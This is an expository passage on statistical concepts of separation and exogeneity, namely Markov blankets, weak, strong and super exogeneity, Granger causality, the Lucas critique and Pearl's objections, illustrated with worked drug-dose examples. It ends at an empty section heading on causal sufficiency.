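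Pooling varied data and fitting an ordinary regression also only partly solves the problem. If hospitals' average symptom scores have variance v, a regression of the level on dose, clearance and symptom gives the symptom a weight of 1/(2 + v). The weight shrinks as v grows but never reaches zero. With v = 8 it is still 0.1, so predictions for a hospital whose symptom scores are 20 units lower would be 2 units too low.

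Pfister and colleagues also applied their method to the levels of 3,939 proteins in the livers of mice on low-fat or high-fat diets, looking for genes related to one known to help make cholesterol. Many of the genes the method selected most often belonged to the known cholesterol pathway or an adjacent one, which is good evidence that it finds relevant genes. However, "stable" here means stable between two diets, and a gene that meets this criterion could still be unstable under a drug or an infection.

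### Blankets over time

In a graph unrolled over time, each variable has a separate node for each day. Suppose a patient's level depends on the previous day's level and dose, and the doctor chooses each dose by comparing the previous day's level with a target written in the chart. The Markov boundary of Wednesday's level then includes its causes on Tuesday, its effects on Thursday, and the other causes of those effects, such as Wednesday's dose. Someone forecasting on Tuesday can use only the Tuesday causes.

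Given Tuesday's level and dose, nothing else up to Tuesday, including the target in the chart, helps predict Wednesday's level. But Thursday's level depends on Wednesday's dose, which depends on the target, so the target is needed for a two-day forecast even though it is safe to omit from a one-day forecast.

To forecast further ahead, the modeller has to add the causes of every variable in the set, then the causes of those, until the set contains all its own causes. In a closely connected system, the set can end up including every variable. A model that passes every test of its one-step predictions may therefore still omit a variable that matters over a hundred steps.

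A different problem arises when a blanket has to separate two parts of a system. For example, a doctor's private notebook and a patient's clearance rate, U, influence each other only through the doses and the blood readings. The current dose and reading still don't screen off one from the other, because the notebook contains earlier readings. Suppose the dose is constant and each day's reading is −U plus independent noise of variance 1. On Tuesday the notebook contains Monday's reading, which has a correlation of −0.58 with clearance even among patients with the same Tuesday reading. Given both readings, the notebook adds no information about clearance.

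Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that there is rarely any reason to expect an organism's internal states to be independent of the outside world given only its current sensations and actions. Given the whole history of sensations and actions, the independence does hold under mild assumptions. Separating sensations from actions matters because a single variable caused by both the organism and its surroundings would be a collider, and conditioning on its history would make the two sides dependent. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition that current sensations and actions are enough to graphs that contain neither time nor feedback.

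Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) proposed an alternative called a causal blanket. Its sensory and active parts summarise whatever in one side's past helps to predict the other side's future.

### Blankets as the boundaries of organisms and agents

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has used Markov blankets to define the boundary between a living thing and its environment. The definition is part of the free energy principle, his theory that self-organising systems persist by minimising a quantity related to how surprising their sensations are.

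In "Life as we know it" (2013), Friston simulated a soup of particles that affect each other at short range. Once the soup had settled, he drew a graph of which particles affected which electrochemically, and labelled the eight most densely connected particles "internal". Their parents, children and children's other parents formed the blanket, which he divided into sensory and active states. On a plot of the soup, the blanket surrounds the internal particles much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

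In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object that this treats a feature of a model as a feature of the world. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are sets of nodes in a graph that somebody has drawn, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries. Friston included electrochemical forces in his graph but left out Newtonian ones without giving a reason, and a different choice could have produced a different blanket. The blanket also doesn't determine what is inside it, because the modeller has to choose the internal nodes first.

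The knee-jerk reflex shows how a patient's Markov blanket can include an object outside the body. Neurons in the spine make the leg kick, and they respond both to commands from the patient's brain and to the tap of a doctor's hammer. If the brain's command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is the child's other parent, so the hammer is part of the patient's blanket. Counting the spinal neurons as internal doesn't solve the problem, because the leg's movement is then their child, and anyone who pushes the leg becomes part of the blanket.

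Friston and colleagues have since suggested a less literal reading, in which "sensory" and "active" only describe the direction of influence. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that the idea then applies so widely that it may explain little about minds in particular. In *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), their response to the 35 commentaries on their article, they still criticise indiscriminate use of the concept. Their objection leaves open whether a real membrane screens off the inside of a cell. It shows that the definition of a blanket cannot settle the question, which requires evidence about particular variables over a particular length of time.

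Some researchers on AI safety want a definition of boundaries for a practical reason, which is to specify what an AI system should not intrude on. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the state of the world into four parts: the inside of a living system (V), an active boundary (A) that mainly the inside controls, a passive boundary (P) that mainly the environment controls, and the environment (E). Two quantities measure leaks from one moment to the next:

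infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

exfiltration = I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Here I(· ; · | ·) is conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when the first two items are independent given the third. Critch combines the values over time, for example by averaging, and calls the result an approximate directed Markov blanket. It is approximate because small leaks are allowed, and directed because it has separate channels in and out.

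This definition works for the doctor's notebook. Infiltration is measured given the present state of the inside, so what the notebook already contains doesn't count as a leak. Tomorrow's notebook depends only on today's notebook and today's reading, so infiltration is zero.

However, both quantities depend on which histories are likely. A locked door and an open door that nobody walks through would get the same score, although only the locked one would stop an intruder. To tell them apart, we would have to ask what happens under an intervention, such as sending someone to try the door.

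Scott Garrabrant, who works on a related theory of agents, welcomed most of Critch's proposal but doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts, since both sides or neither may seem to control some features. Critch suggested assigning each feature to the side with more control over it, which could be measured with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Garrabrant also thought it a mistake to treat the parts as physical nodes.

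Abram Demski raised a similar worry in *Agent Boundaries Aren’t Markov Blankets* (2023), crediting the argument to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose the variables of a physical model describe what is in each small region of space at each moment, and a nurse goes to whichever of two rooms has an alarm. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes, chosen before anyone knows which alarm will ring. A set drawn around the first room misses the nurse half the time, and a set drawn around both rooms includes much that is not the nurse. The modeller could instead use variables that follow the nurse, but that model would already identify the nurse, so the blanket isn't needed for that.

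John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any random variable that makes the two sides independent, not just a set of nodes. An example is the temperature at the nurse's skin, wherever the nurse is. Demski accepted this and added a note that the argument had unnecessarily assumed a close relation between blankets and a causal model. Wentworth agreed that the simplest version of the idea lacks an account of where the agent is.

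Demski pointed out a drawback of the more general definition. A variable like "the temperature at the nurse's skin" is a complicated function of the whole physical state and isn't a node in the causal graph, so it has no arrows into or out of it. Without arrows, it is hard to identify the nurse's inputs and outputs, which Critch's definition requires. Another commenter suggested building a second, higher-level causal model in which each intervention matches some intervention on the physical one. That would restore the inputs and outputs, but the modeller would first have to decide which physical states count as the nurse, which the blanket was supposed to determine.

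## Weak and strong exogeneity

A model may not have to explain every variable it includes. A model of blood levels needs the dose X, but it may not need an equation for how doctors choose X. Economists have long called a variable exogenous if it comes from outside the system they are modelling.

In *Exogeneity*, a 1979 working paper that became a much-cited article in 1983, Engle, Hendry and Richard complained that nobody had defined the term unambiguously. Many definitions required X to be uncorrelated with the disturbance in the equation for Y, but the disturbance depends on which coefficient the analyst has in mind. In the dose example, the residual Y − X is uncorrelated with the dose by construction, whereas Y − 2X is correlated with it because of how doctors prescribe.

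Engle and colleagues therefore wrote their definitions in terms of the distributions of the observed variables. A variable X is exogenous for a particular purpose if an analyst can take its values as given without losing relevant information. The model then includes X but not an equation for it.

### When the equation for X can go

Any joint distribution of dose and level is a product of two factors:

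P(x, y; θ) = P(y | x; λ₁) P(x; λ₂)

The first factor is the conditional model and the second is the marginal model. If the variables are jointly normal, θ consists of two means, two variances and a covariance. The factorisation turns these five numbers into λ₁ (the intercept, slope and residual variance of the regression) and λ₂ (the mean and variance of X). In the hospital with compensating doctors, λ₁ = (0, 1, 3) and λ₂ = (0, 2).

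X is weakly exogenous for a parameter of interest if

- the parameter depends only on λ₁, and
- λ₁ and λ₂ are free to vary independently, so that no value of one rules out any value of the other.

Under these conditions, the log-likelihood (which the analyst maximises to estimate the parameters) is the sum of a part that contains only λ₁ and a part that contains only λ₂, so maximising the first part alone gives the same estimate of λ₁ as maximising the whole.

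The dose is weakly exogenous for the regression slope of 1, because the slope is one of the numbers in λ₁. It is not weakly exogenous for the causal effect of 2. The three hospitals compared earlier have the same λ₁, but their doses have effects of 2, 1 and 0, so the effect can't be a function of λ₁. Adding the marginal model wouldn't determine the effect either, since the hospitals also have the same λ₂.

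With more variables in the records, the marginal model can matter. Suppose they include the doctor's habits D, which served earlier as an instrument for the effect of the dose. The model of X given D is X = πD + U, with π = 1. Regressing Y on X and D gives coefficients of 0 and 2, and the effect of the dose is

(coefficient on X) + (coefficient on D) / π = 0 + 2/1 = 2

The analyst needs π, which comes from the equation for X, and so cannot omit that equation. If instead the records include clearance, the slope on the dose in the regression of Y on X and U is 2. The dose is then weakly exogenous for its own effect, provided that the prescribing rule and the physiology can vary independently.

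Skilful doctors can violate that condition. Let the prescribing rule be X = kU + e and the physiology Y = βX + γU + e′. If the doctors are known to compensate exactly for U, then βk + γ = 0, so the prescribing rule carries information about the drug's effect. An analyst who ignores the rule can still estimate γ without bias, but in large samples needs about 11% more patients for the same precision.

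Pollock, in *Weak Exogeneity*, gives an example from farming. This year's harvest determines the price, and the price determines next year's harvest:

price = β × (this year's harvest) + noise

harvest = π × (last year's price) + noise

Both variables are logarithms, measured as deviations from their averages. Each year, βπ times the previous year's price deviation carries over, so the market is stable only if |βπ| < 1. If the market is stable and π is 0.5, then β must lie between −2 and 2. The harvest equation therefore contains information about β, so the harvest is not weakly exogenous for β, even though farmers fix the harvest before the market sets the price.

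Weak exogeneity does not require X to cause Y. We could also factorise the joint distribution as P(x | y) P(y). Regressing dose on blood level gives a slope of 0.4, and blood level is weakly exogenous for that slope, although it has no effect on the dose. Pollock says that Engle and colleagues changed the meaning of "exogeneity" so much that it applies to equations with no structural or behavioural interpretation. Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, calls their treatment formal but problematic.

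### Forecasting when the outcome feeds back

Now suppose that blood levels persist from day to day and that doctors cut the dose after a high reading:

Yₜ = 0.5Yₜ₋₁ + Xₜ + εₜ

Xₜ = −0.4Yₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

The noise terms are independent of each other and from day to day. ε has variance 1 and η has variance 0.16. The dose is weakly exogenous for the coefficients 0.5 and 1, so an analyst can estimate them without modelling the doctors. But it isn't weakly exogenous for every parameter that describes the level. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

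Yₜ = 0.1Yₜ₋₁ + ηₜ + εₜ

so under the doctors' care, only a tenth of any deviation remains the next day. That tenth is 0.5 − 0.4, which combines a coefficient from each equation. Nymoen (2014), in *Exogeneity*, makes the same distinction between the coefficients of a conditional model and the dynamics of the whole system.

The economist Clive Granger proposed a concept in 1969 that helps here. Y does not Granger-cause X if the past of Y adds nothing to a prediction of X from X's own past:

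P(xₜ | past of X and Y) = P(xₜ | past of X)

In the example, levels do Granger-cause doses. X is strongly exogenous if it is weakly exogenous and Y does not Granger-cause it.

Weak exogeneity is enough to estimate the conditional model's parameters and to predict tomorrow's level from a known dose, but forecasting several days ahead from an assumed sequence of doses requires strong exogeneity. For example, suppose today's level is 4 units above average and a forecaster assumes average doses for the next three days. The conditional model predicts levels of 2, 1 and 0.5 units above average. But the doctors will adjust the doses in response to the high reading, so the expected levels are 0.4, 0.04 and 0.004. Hendry (2017) explains in *Granger Causality* that the assumed doses cannot come true if the outcome will alter them.

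The forecaster can fix this by restoring the equation for X and forecasting both variables together. Alternatively, the hospital could remove the feedback by enforcing average doses whatever the readings. The forecast of 2, 1 and 0.5 would then be right if the equation for Y stayed the same under the new policy, which is the extra requirement of super exogeneity.

Feedback also undermines the common check of feeding a model the recorded inputs and comparing the simulated outcomes with the real ones. Hendry reports that he and Richard showed in 1982 that such simulations are invalid if the outcomes Granger-cause the inputs. The table shows how badly they can mislead in the dose example. It compares the correct model with two wrong ones, a constant prediction and a model without memory in which the level is 0.33 times the same day's dose.

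| Model | Error variance one day ahead | Error variance when replaying the recorded doses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Level always average | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Level = 0.33 × dose | 1.13 | 1.13 |

The correct model ranks last in the replay. Its simulated levels drift away from the real ones because the recorded doses were responses to the real levels and do not correct the simulated ones. An analyst who chose a model by its performance in the replay would pick the third, which understates the same-day effect of the dose by two thirds.

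Any system that adjusts its outputs to past outcomes violates strong exogeneity. A central bank that sets interest rates in response to inflation does this, as would an AI system that reads blood levels before choosing doses. Strong exogeneity could be restored only by making the system stop responding to outcomes, which would defeat its purpose. A model that predicts more than one step ahead therefore needs to include the system's response rule.

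### Leaving out a variable altogether

Hendry's theory of reduction also covers dropping a variable itself, along with its equation. The starting point is the data-generating process, meaning the joint distribution of everything that plays a part. The modeller reaches a usable model by discarding pieces of this distribution and has to check at each step whether the discarded piece contained relevant information. Dropping a variable loses nothing if

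- its past does not help to predict the retained variables, given their own past, and
- the parameters of interest can be recovered from the distribution of the retained variables alone, with no further information in the parameters of the part that was dropped.

The first condition is that the omitted variable does not Granger-cause the retained ones. In the original dose example, each patient appears in the records once and independently of the others, so there are no past values to consider and only the second condition matters. The second condition holds for the regression slope but not for the effect of the dose.

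The second condition also guards against links that don't show up from day to day. Suppose the pharmacy's stock of the drug never helps to predict the next day's doses, but a change in the pharmacy's ordering policy makes doctors adopt a new prescribing rule. A test within the period before or after the change would find that stock is irrelevant. Hendry warns that such a test misses a real connection because it treats as fixed the parameters that the omitted part of the system can change.

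Even the first condition is difficult to check. Granger's original definition compared predictions with and without a variable, given all the information in the universe. Nobody has this information, so in practice analysts test whether the past of one variable improves predictions within a small set of variables. Hendry calls the result *empirical* Granger causality or non-causality. Variables missing from the set can create or hide empirical causality.

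To see how an omission can create Granger causality, suppose a patient's diet Z varies independently from day to day, and affects the pulse A after one day and the blood level B after two:

Aₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + noise

Bₜ = Zₜ₋₂ + noise

All three sources of variation have variance 1. Yesterday's pulse has a correlation of 0.5 with today's level, so if nobody records the diet, the pulse Granger-causes the level. Slowing the pulse with a drug would not change the level. If past diet were recorded, the pulse would add nothing to the prediction.

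An omission can also hide a real effect. Let today's dose and clearance determine tomorrow's level:

Xₜ = Uₜ + eₜ

Yₜ₊₁ = 2Xₜ − 4Uₜ + e′ₜ₊₁

where U, e and e′ again have variance 1 and are independent of each other and from day to day. Clearance now lowers the level by 4 per unit instead of 2. The covariance of today's dose with tomorrow's level is 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0, so when clearance is missing, past doses are useless for predicting the level. Each extra unit of dose still raises it by 2.

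Unnoticed changes over time cause similar mistakes. Hendry considers two variables that never influence each other but whose averages shift together. If the analyst assumes constant averages, past values of one variable help to predict the other because they contain information about the shift. Genuine relationships can also change. Under the gold standard, movements of money determined interest rates in the participating countries, while under floating exchange rates, interest rates can drive currency flows. A test that pools a century of data could miss both relationships.

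Hendry concludes that tests on a limited set of variables cannot establish or rule out causality, and criticises the many studies that claim to find causality using only two variables. The tests are still useful for deciding whether a variable improves forecasts while conditions stay the same.

### What the tests presuppose

Weak exogeneity is sometimes true by construction. Nymoen points out that for stationary series, roughly those whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, the variables in a conditional model are weakly exogenous if the parameters of interest are the model's own coefficients. In that case, there is nothing to test. A test is possible when the parameter of interest is something else, such as a causal effect, and the analyst has outside information about it.

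The Durbin–Wu–Hausman test uses an instrument to test whether X is weakly exogenous. The analyst regresses X on the instrument and adds the residuals to the regression of Y on X. If the coefficient on the residuals is significant, the equation for X contains information about the effect of X on Y, and the test rejects weak exogeneity.

The test works well in the dose example with the doctor's habits D as the instrument. Because X = D + U, the residual from regressing X on D is the missing clearance rate U. Adding this residual to the outcome regression changes the coefficient on the dose from 1 to 2. The residual's own coefficient is −2 rather than 0, so the test rejects exogeneity.

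The test depends on a valid instrument. Suppose the instrument is the pharmacy's ledger, which lists each dose with random copying errors. The ledger predicts the dose, but it is related to clearance in the same way as the dose. The ordinary regression and the instrumental estimate then both give 1, the residuals have a coefficient of zero, and the test does not detect that the dose is endogenous, however many patients there are. A rejection can also mislead, because the records would look the same if the dose had no effect and the doctor's habits changed the level by some other route. Rejecting exogeneity would then be correct, but the instrumental estimate of 2 would be wrong.

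Testing strong exogeneity also requires a test for Granger causality, usually done by regressing X on its own past and the past of Y. In the example with feedback, this test would easily detect the doctors' reactions to blood levels. However, it includes only the chosen variables, so a positive result could also come from an omitted variable, such as the patient's diet.

Weak exogeneity is easier to test in some series that are not stationary. Two prices are cointegrated if each drifts without returning to a fixed average but some combination of them, Y − βX, does return to one. If only Y adjusts when the combination is away from its average, β does not appear in the equation for X. If X also adjusts, β appears in both equations and X is not weakly exogenous for it. The analyst can therefore test weak exogeneity by checking whether X responds to these deviations. Pradel and Rault (2003) argue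 that the existing exogeneity conditions for such models place overly strong constraints on the long-run relationships, and that they are sufficient but not necessary, so a variable that fails them may still be exogenous.

*Causality versus Serial Correlation* (Andriollo, 2026) tests for omitted variables more directly. Macroeconomists often estimate "shocks", the parts of policy or uncertainty that nobody could have predicted, and trace their effects through the economy. If past values of an omitted variable predict an estimated shock, the estimate has not isolated an unpredictable change. Older tests add up the squared correlations between present shocks and past values of the omitted variables. They can wrongly indicate a problem when past shocks affect the omitted variables, as real shocks would be expected to. Andriollo's test subtracts the contribution of this reverse influence.

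Andriollo applied the test to widely used measures of uncertainty and monetary policy shocks, using summaries of large macroeconomic and financial datasets as the omitted variables. A substantial proportion failed, including shocks to a well-known index of economic policy uncertainty. When Andriollo added the missing information to an earlier published study of these shocks, the estimated response of inflation changed from slightly negative to strongly positive. But the test can only examine omitted variables for which data exist, and it has limited power to detect some nonlinear relationships.

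Andriollo calls the property under test "weak exogeneity", defined as shocks having an expected value of zero given their own past and the past of the omitted variables. This differs from the condition of Engle and colleagues because it doesn't involve parameters of interest or whether they vary freely. A report that a variable "passed a test of weak exogeneity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the test used.

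### Leamer's objection

In *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?* (Leamer, 1985), the econometrician Edward Leamer objected that weak exogeneity mixes up two questions: whether a relationship would survive a change in how X arises, and whether an analyst can estimate it efficiently without the equation for X. Leamer's counterexample has the same coefficient β in two equations:

y = α + βx + u

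x = γ + βw + v

The noise terms u and v are independent. Intervening on v would change how x arises but not the distribution of y given x, so x is exogenous by Leamer's definition. By Engle and colleagues' definition, x is not even weakly exogenous for β, because the second equation provides additional information about β.

The objection is correct when the goal is to predict the result of an action. In Leamer's example, ignoring the second equation loses some precision but causes no bias. In the dose example, X is weakly exogenous for a slope of 1, but that slope gives the wrong answer when someone sets the dose. Weak exogeneity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting interventions. Engle and colleagues designed it for estimation and defined super exogeneity for interventions. But super exogeneity includes weak exogeneity, so it also excludes Leamer's x, even though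 the conditional model would predict the intervention correctly.

Leamer wanted to call Granger causality "precedence", because the tests show only that one variable regularly comes before another. He wanted "exogenous" to mean that the distribution of y given x stays the same under each of a specified set of changes to how x arises. He doubted that any definition of exogeneity could be both useful and testable, because one cannot tell from data collected before a change which features of the system will survive it.

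## Super exogeneity and changes of policy

In the early 1970s, the large forecasting models of the American economy implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the models could not support this conclusion, however well they forecast. Their equations described how people had behaved under past policies, and people would behave differently under a new one. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

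### Why behaviour changes with policy

Lucas's example about inflation begins with sellers who know the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices have gone up. They therefore produce somewhat more whenever prices rise faster than they expected:

output = normal output + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

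Suppose b is 0.5, and inflation has varied randomly around an average of 2% for so long that everyone expects 2%. An economist who regresses output on inflation will find a stable relationship, in which each extra point of inflation goes with half a per cent more output. A government that relies on this relationship and raises average inflation to 6% will expect output to stay 2% higher. But once people expect 6%, average output returns to normal, because the intercept of the regression has fallen by 2.

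The slope can change as well. Sellers respond strongly to their own price if the general price level is usually predictable, since a rise is then probably news about their own market. In Lucas's model, b is proportional to

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value. If the two variances start out equal and a more erratic policy makes σ² four times as large, b falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

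Errors of this kind can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much an American tax credit for investment increased firms' purchases of equipment, assuming that firms expected each tax change to be permanent. A firm that expects the credit to end soon has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if a credit is typically off for five years and on for one, switching it on would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit, or probably somewhat less if firms adjust slowly.

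The models' good short-term forecasts are not evidence against the critique. Forecasters regularly used recent errors to correct the intercepts of their equations, which keeps the next forecast accurate but doesn't help predict the effects of an untried policy.

Lucas thought economists could still predict the effects of some policies. In another of his examples, people spend a fixed fraction k of what they think is their permanent income. An equation that predicts spending from present and past incomes can fit very well, but its coefficients depend on how incomes used to vary. If the government announces a permanent rise in income, spending immediately goes up by k times the rise. The equation predicts only a fraction 1 − dw of this in the first year, where d is the discount factor (how much people value a dollar of next year's income relative to a dollar now) and w is the weight they give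 to past income when judging what is permanent. With d = 0.95 and w = 0.6, the fraction is 43%. An economist who knows k and understands how people form expectations can predict the response correctly if people also know about the policy. Lucas saw no way to predict responses to arbitrary, unannounced policies.

Leamer complained in 1985 that economists had been remarkably quick to accept Lucas's untested theoretical suggestion. Most of the empirical work that followed Lucas assumed that people's expectations had already settled, an assumption Leamer did not think worth taking seriously. He also saw no convincing evidence that mistaken expectations were important. Lucas's argument shows that a relationship can break down when policy changes, but how far a particular relationship does so is an empirical question.

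### Adding invariance to weak exogeneity

Engle, Hendry and Richard defined super exogeneity for relationships that do survive. As before, let λ₁ stand for the parameters of the conditional model P(y | x) and λ₂ for those of the marginal model P(x). X is super exogenous for a parameter of interest, with respect to a class C of changes in the process generating X, if

- X is weakly exogenous for that parameter, and
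- λ₁ stays the same when any change in C alters λ₂.

The second requirement, invariance, goes beyond the weak exogeneity requirement that λ₁ and λ₂ be free to vary independently. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, point out that parameters can meet the weak exogeneity requirement even if changing λ₂ would change λ₁.

The dose example shows how. The dose is weakly exogenous for the regression slope. Now suppose doctors become less consistent, so that the variance of e in X = U + e rises from 1 to 4. The variance of the dose is then 5, its covariance with the level is 2 × 5 − 2 × 1 = 8, and the slope is 8/5 = 1.6. In general, if e has variance v, the slope is

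2 − 2/(1 + v)

The drug acts in the same way throughout, through Y = 2X − 2U + e′, but the regression gives different results under different policies:

| How the hospital sets doses | Slope | Variance around the line | Chance of exceeding 8 at dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = U + e, with Var(e) = 1 | 1 | 3 | about 0.2% |
| X = U + e, with Var(e) = 4 | 1.6 | 4.2 | about 6% |
| Dose unrelated to U | 2 | 5 | about 19% |

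The more the dose varies for reasons unrelated to clearance, the less well it predicts clearance, and the closer the slope is to the drug's true effect. If the records include clearance, the regression of Y on X and U has the same coefficients and residual variance under all three policies. The dose is then super exogenous for its own effect with respect to these changes.

### The class of changes

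A claim of super exogeneity is incomplete until the modeller names the class C. Hendry and Santos write that "No DGPs [data-generating processes] can be invariant for all possible changes". Leamer had objected that the 1983 definition referred to every intervention that affects X, even though some of these will always change the relationship too. For example, economists often treat people's tastes as fixed, but a suitable chemical could alter them. He also noted that economists rarely state which interventions they have in mind.

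A relationship that changes under one policy can stay the same under another. Suppose the hospital with compensating doctors starts sending patients elsewhere if their doctor chooses a dose above 2. The distribution of doses changes, but patients given a dose of 1 have the same clearance rates and blood levels as before. The misleading slope of 1 is therefore invariant to any policy that selects patients by dose alone, even though it changes to 1.6 when the doctors are made less consistent.

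In Leamer's medical example, patients in a trial know whether they are getting a new drug, so some of their improvement may come from expecting to feel better. The result still applies when other doctors give the drug openly, because their patients will expect the same. It may not apply to patients who receive the drug without knowing it.

### Four conditions

In 1993 Engle and Hendry set out four conditions for super exogeneity in a regression with constant coefficients, which Hendry and Santos restate. Leaving aside past values, suppose X and Y are jointly normal in each period but their means, variances and covariance can change between periods. Suppose also that economic theory implies

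mean of Y = μ + β × (mean of X)

Here β is the parameter of interest, the effect on average Y of a policy that raises average X by one unit. Let γ be the slope of the regression of Y on X within a period. Since a regression line passes through the means, the prediction of Y from X is

μ + (β − γ) × (mean of X) + γX

In the dose example β is 2 and γ is 1, so the prediction is X plus the average dose. In the inflation example β is 0, because average inflation has no effect on average output, and γ is 0.5. The prediction is normal output plus half of actual inflation minus half of average inflation.

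One condition is that γ be constant, which means that the variance of X and its covariance with Y can change only in proportion to each other. This condition fails when doctors become less consistent.

Another condition is that β equals γ, which makes X weakly exogenous for β and removes the mean of X from the prediction. This condition can fail even if γ never changes. If doctors all begin to prescribe two units more than before, the regression line becomes X + 2. A patient whose dose is one unit above average has a level one unit above average, but raising everyone's dose by one unit raises the average level by two. Hendry and Santos connect this condition with the Lucas critique, in which people respond to the value of X they expect while the economist's regression uses the actual value.

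The parameters of the conditional model must also be invariant to the changes in C. Past data can satisfy the other conditions even when this one is false. Suppose a ward has always assigned doses by lottery with the same average, so that β and γ are both 2. Some drugs, taken for long enough, make the liver break them down faster. If the ward doubles its average dose and this happens, an extra unit of dose might raise the level by only 1.5. The ward could not have predicted this from its old records. Its patients' bodies would have adapted to the policy, much as people do in Lucas's examples.

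Finally, the variance around the regression line must be constant. Hendry and Santos treat this as part of having a well-specified model, because the variance can change for reasons unrelated to super exogeneity. The variance still matters for calculating risk, because a model with the right slope but the wrong variance can understate the chance of a toxic level.

These conditions can fail separately. For instance, β and γ could equal each other in every period but change from one period to the next. X would then be weakly exogenous throughout, but no single regression would fit all periods.

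### Pearl's reading

Pearl asked many econometricians what they could conclude from learning that a variable is super exogenous, and how they would determine whether it is from a completely specified model. Some answered that the concept no longer played any role in econometrics. Others considered the 1983 article one of the most important in the field but thought a proper answer would take volumes.

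Pearl's own answer is that super exogeneity means the absence of confounding:

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x)

Given a causal model, it is easy to decide by inspection whether X is super exogenous, using the back-door criterion or, in a system of equations, checking that X is independent of every error term that affects Y. In the dose example, the error term −2U + e′ is correlated with the dose, so the dose is not super exogenous. An experiment could also test this by setting X to x and comparing the resulting distribution of Y with P(y | x) from the records.

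This reading is correct for changes that set X from outside without regard to anything that affects Y. P(y | x) is invariant to all such changes if and only if it equals P(y | do(x)). For other classes of changes, one condition can hold without the other. The policy of sending away patients on high doses leaves P(y | x) unchanged even though clearance is a confounder. Leamer's case of two equations with a shared coefficient has no confounding but fails weak exogeneity.

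A more troublesome case is a ward that at first assigns doses by lottery. There is no confounding, and the regression slope is 2. The ward then lets doctors who know each patient's clearance rate choose the dose. Among patients on dose 3, the average level falls from 6 to 3, so the old regression mispredicts under the new policy. The drug's effect is still 2, and Pearl's equation held in the old records. The equation guarantees correct predictions when someone sets the dose blindly, but not when the new policy responds to a variable that the model omits.

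### Does the definition depend on notation?

Pearl also argues that definitions of exogeneity in terms of parameters depend on how the modeller writes the model down. Take two binary variables, such as treatment X and recovery Y. Their joint distribution can be written with four numbers, p₀₀, p₀₁, p₁₀ and p₁₁, where pᵢⱼ is the probability that X = i and Y = j. Then

P(X = 1) = p₁₀ + p₁₁

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = p₁₁ / (p₁₀ + p₁₁)

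and likewise for X = 0. Every parameter in the conditional model also appears in the marginal model. A popular textbook by William Greene calls X exogenous if the parameters of the conditional distribution do not appear in the marginal distribution and are functionally unrelated to those that do. By that definition, X could never be exogenous.

The same distribution can also be written with three numbers:

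q₁ = P(X = 1)

q₀₁ = P(Y = 1 | X = 0)

q₁₁ = P(Y = 1 | X = 1)

Now the two models share no parameters, so X would always be exogenous. Pearl finds it inconceivable that a concept needed for estimation and decisions should be so sensitive to notation.

Whether a quantity can be calculated from the conditional model alone does not depend on the notation. The odds ratio p₀₀p₁₁ / (p₀₁p₁₀) can be calculated this way. If 80% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients recover, it is 4, whatever share of patients received treatment. Calculating the ratio p₀₀p₀₁ / (p₁₀p₁₁) requires P(x) as well. With the same recovery rates, this ratio is about 1.6 if half of the patients received treatment and 25 if a fifth did.

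The objection defeats Greene's wording, but it has less force against weak exogeneity as Engle and colleagues defined it. Their definition allows the modeller to rewrite the parameters as λ₁ and λ₂ before checking whether these can vary freely. An analyst who starts from the four p's can derive the three q's, which are free to take any values between 0 and 1, so both notations give the same answer.

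Invariance is harder to defend, because it concerns what would happen if P(x) changed, and a joint distribution of X and Y does not contain that information. The three hospitals with identical records have the same joint distribution, but they would respond differently if each began to assign doses by lottery. The slope would become 2 in the hospital with compensating doctors, stay at 1 in the hospital with no hidden cause, and fall to 0 in the hospital with the faulty test. The dose is therefore super exogenous with respect to this change only in the hospital with no hidden cause. Pearl mainly criticizes Hendry and others for defining the data-generating process as a joint distribution and then expecting to answer causal questions from it.

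Under Pearl's proposed replacement, P(y | x) is invariant to changes in P(x) if it stays the same when only the model parameters that determine P(x) change. In the dose example, the variance of e is one of these parameters, and changing it alters the slope, so P(y | x) is not invariant. On its own, this definition still depends on notation, since it gives different answers for the p's and the q's. It works only if each parameter belongs to a causal mechanism that an intervention can change separately, and establishing that requires a causal model.

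### What econometricians gain from a named class

Economists seldom have a causal model that everyone accepts, let alone a completely specified one, but they do have records of periods under different policies. An econometrician can specify a class of changes, such as rises and falls in the average interest rate, and check whether the relationship stayed the same when changes of that kind happened in the past.

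Hendry argues that this is the right requirement for policy because changing a policy instrument almost always shifts its average level. Suppose the intercept in the equation for Y is κ times the intercept in the equation for the policy instrument X. When the government raises X by δ, the intercept for Y moves by κδ, so a calculation that holds it fixed gives the wrong answer. Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998), in *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, also treat exogeneity and invariance as central to reliable policy analysis.

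Hendry reports that statistical tests could reveal a failure of invariance before a government carries out a policy. Such evidence is most useful for policies that resemble earlier ones. It would have helped little with the investment tax credit of 1962. Lucas thought the credit's effects were difficult and perhaps impossible to assess accurately because, with a new policy, nobody could tell what rule firms believed the government was following.

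### Comparison with causal sufficiency

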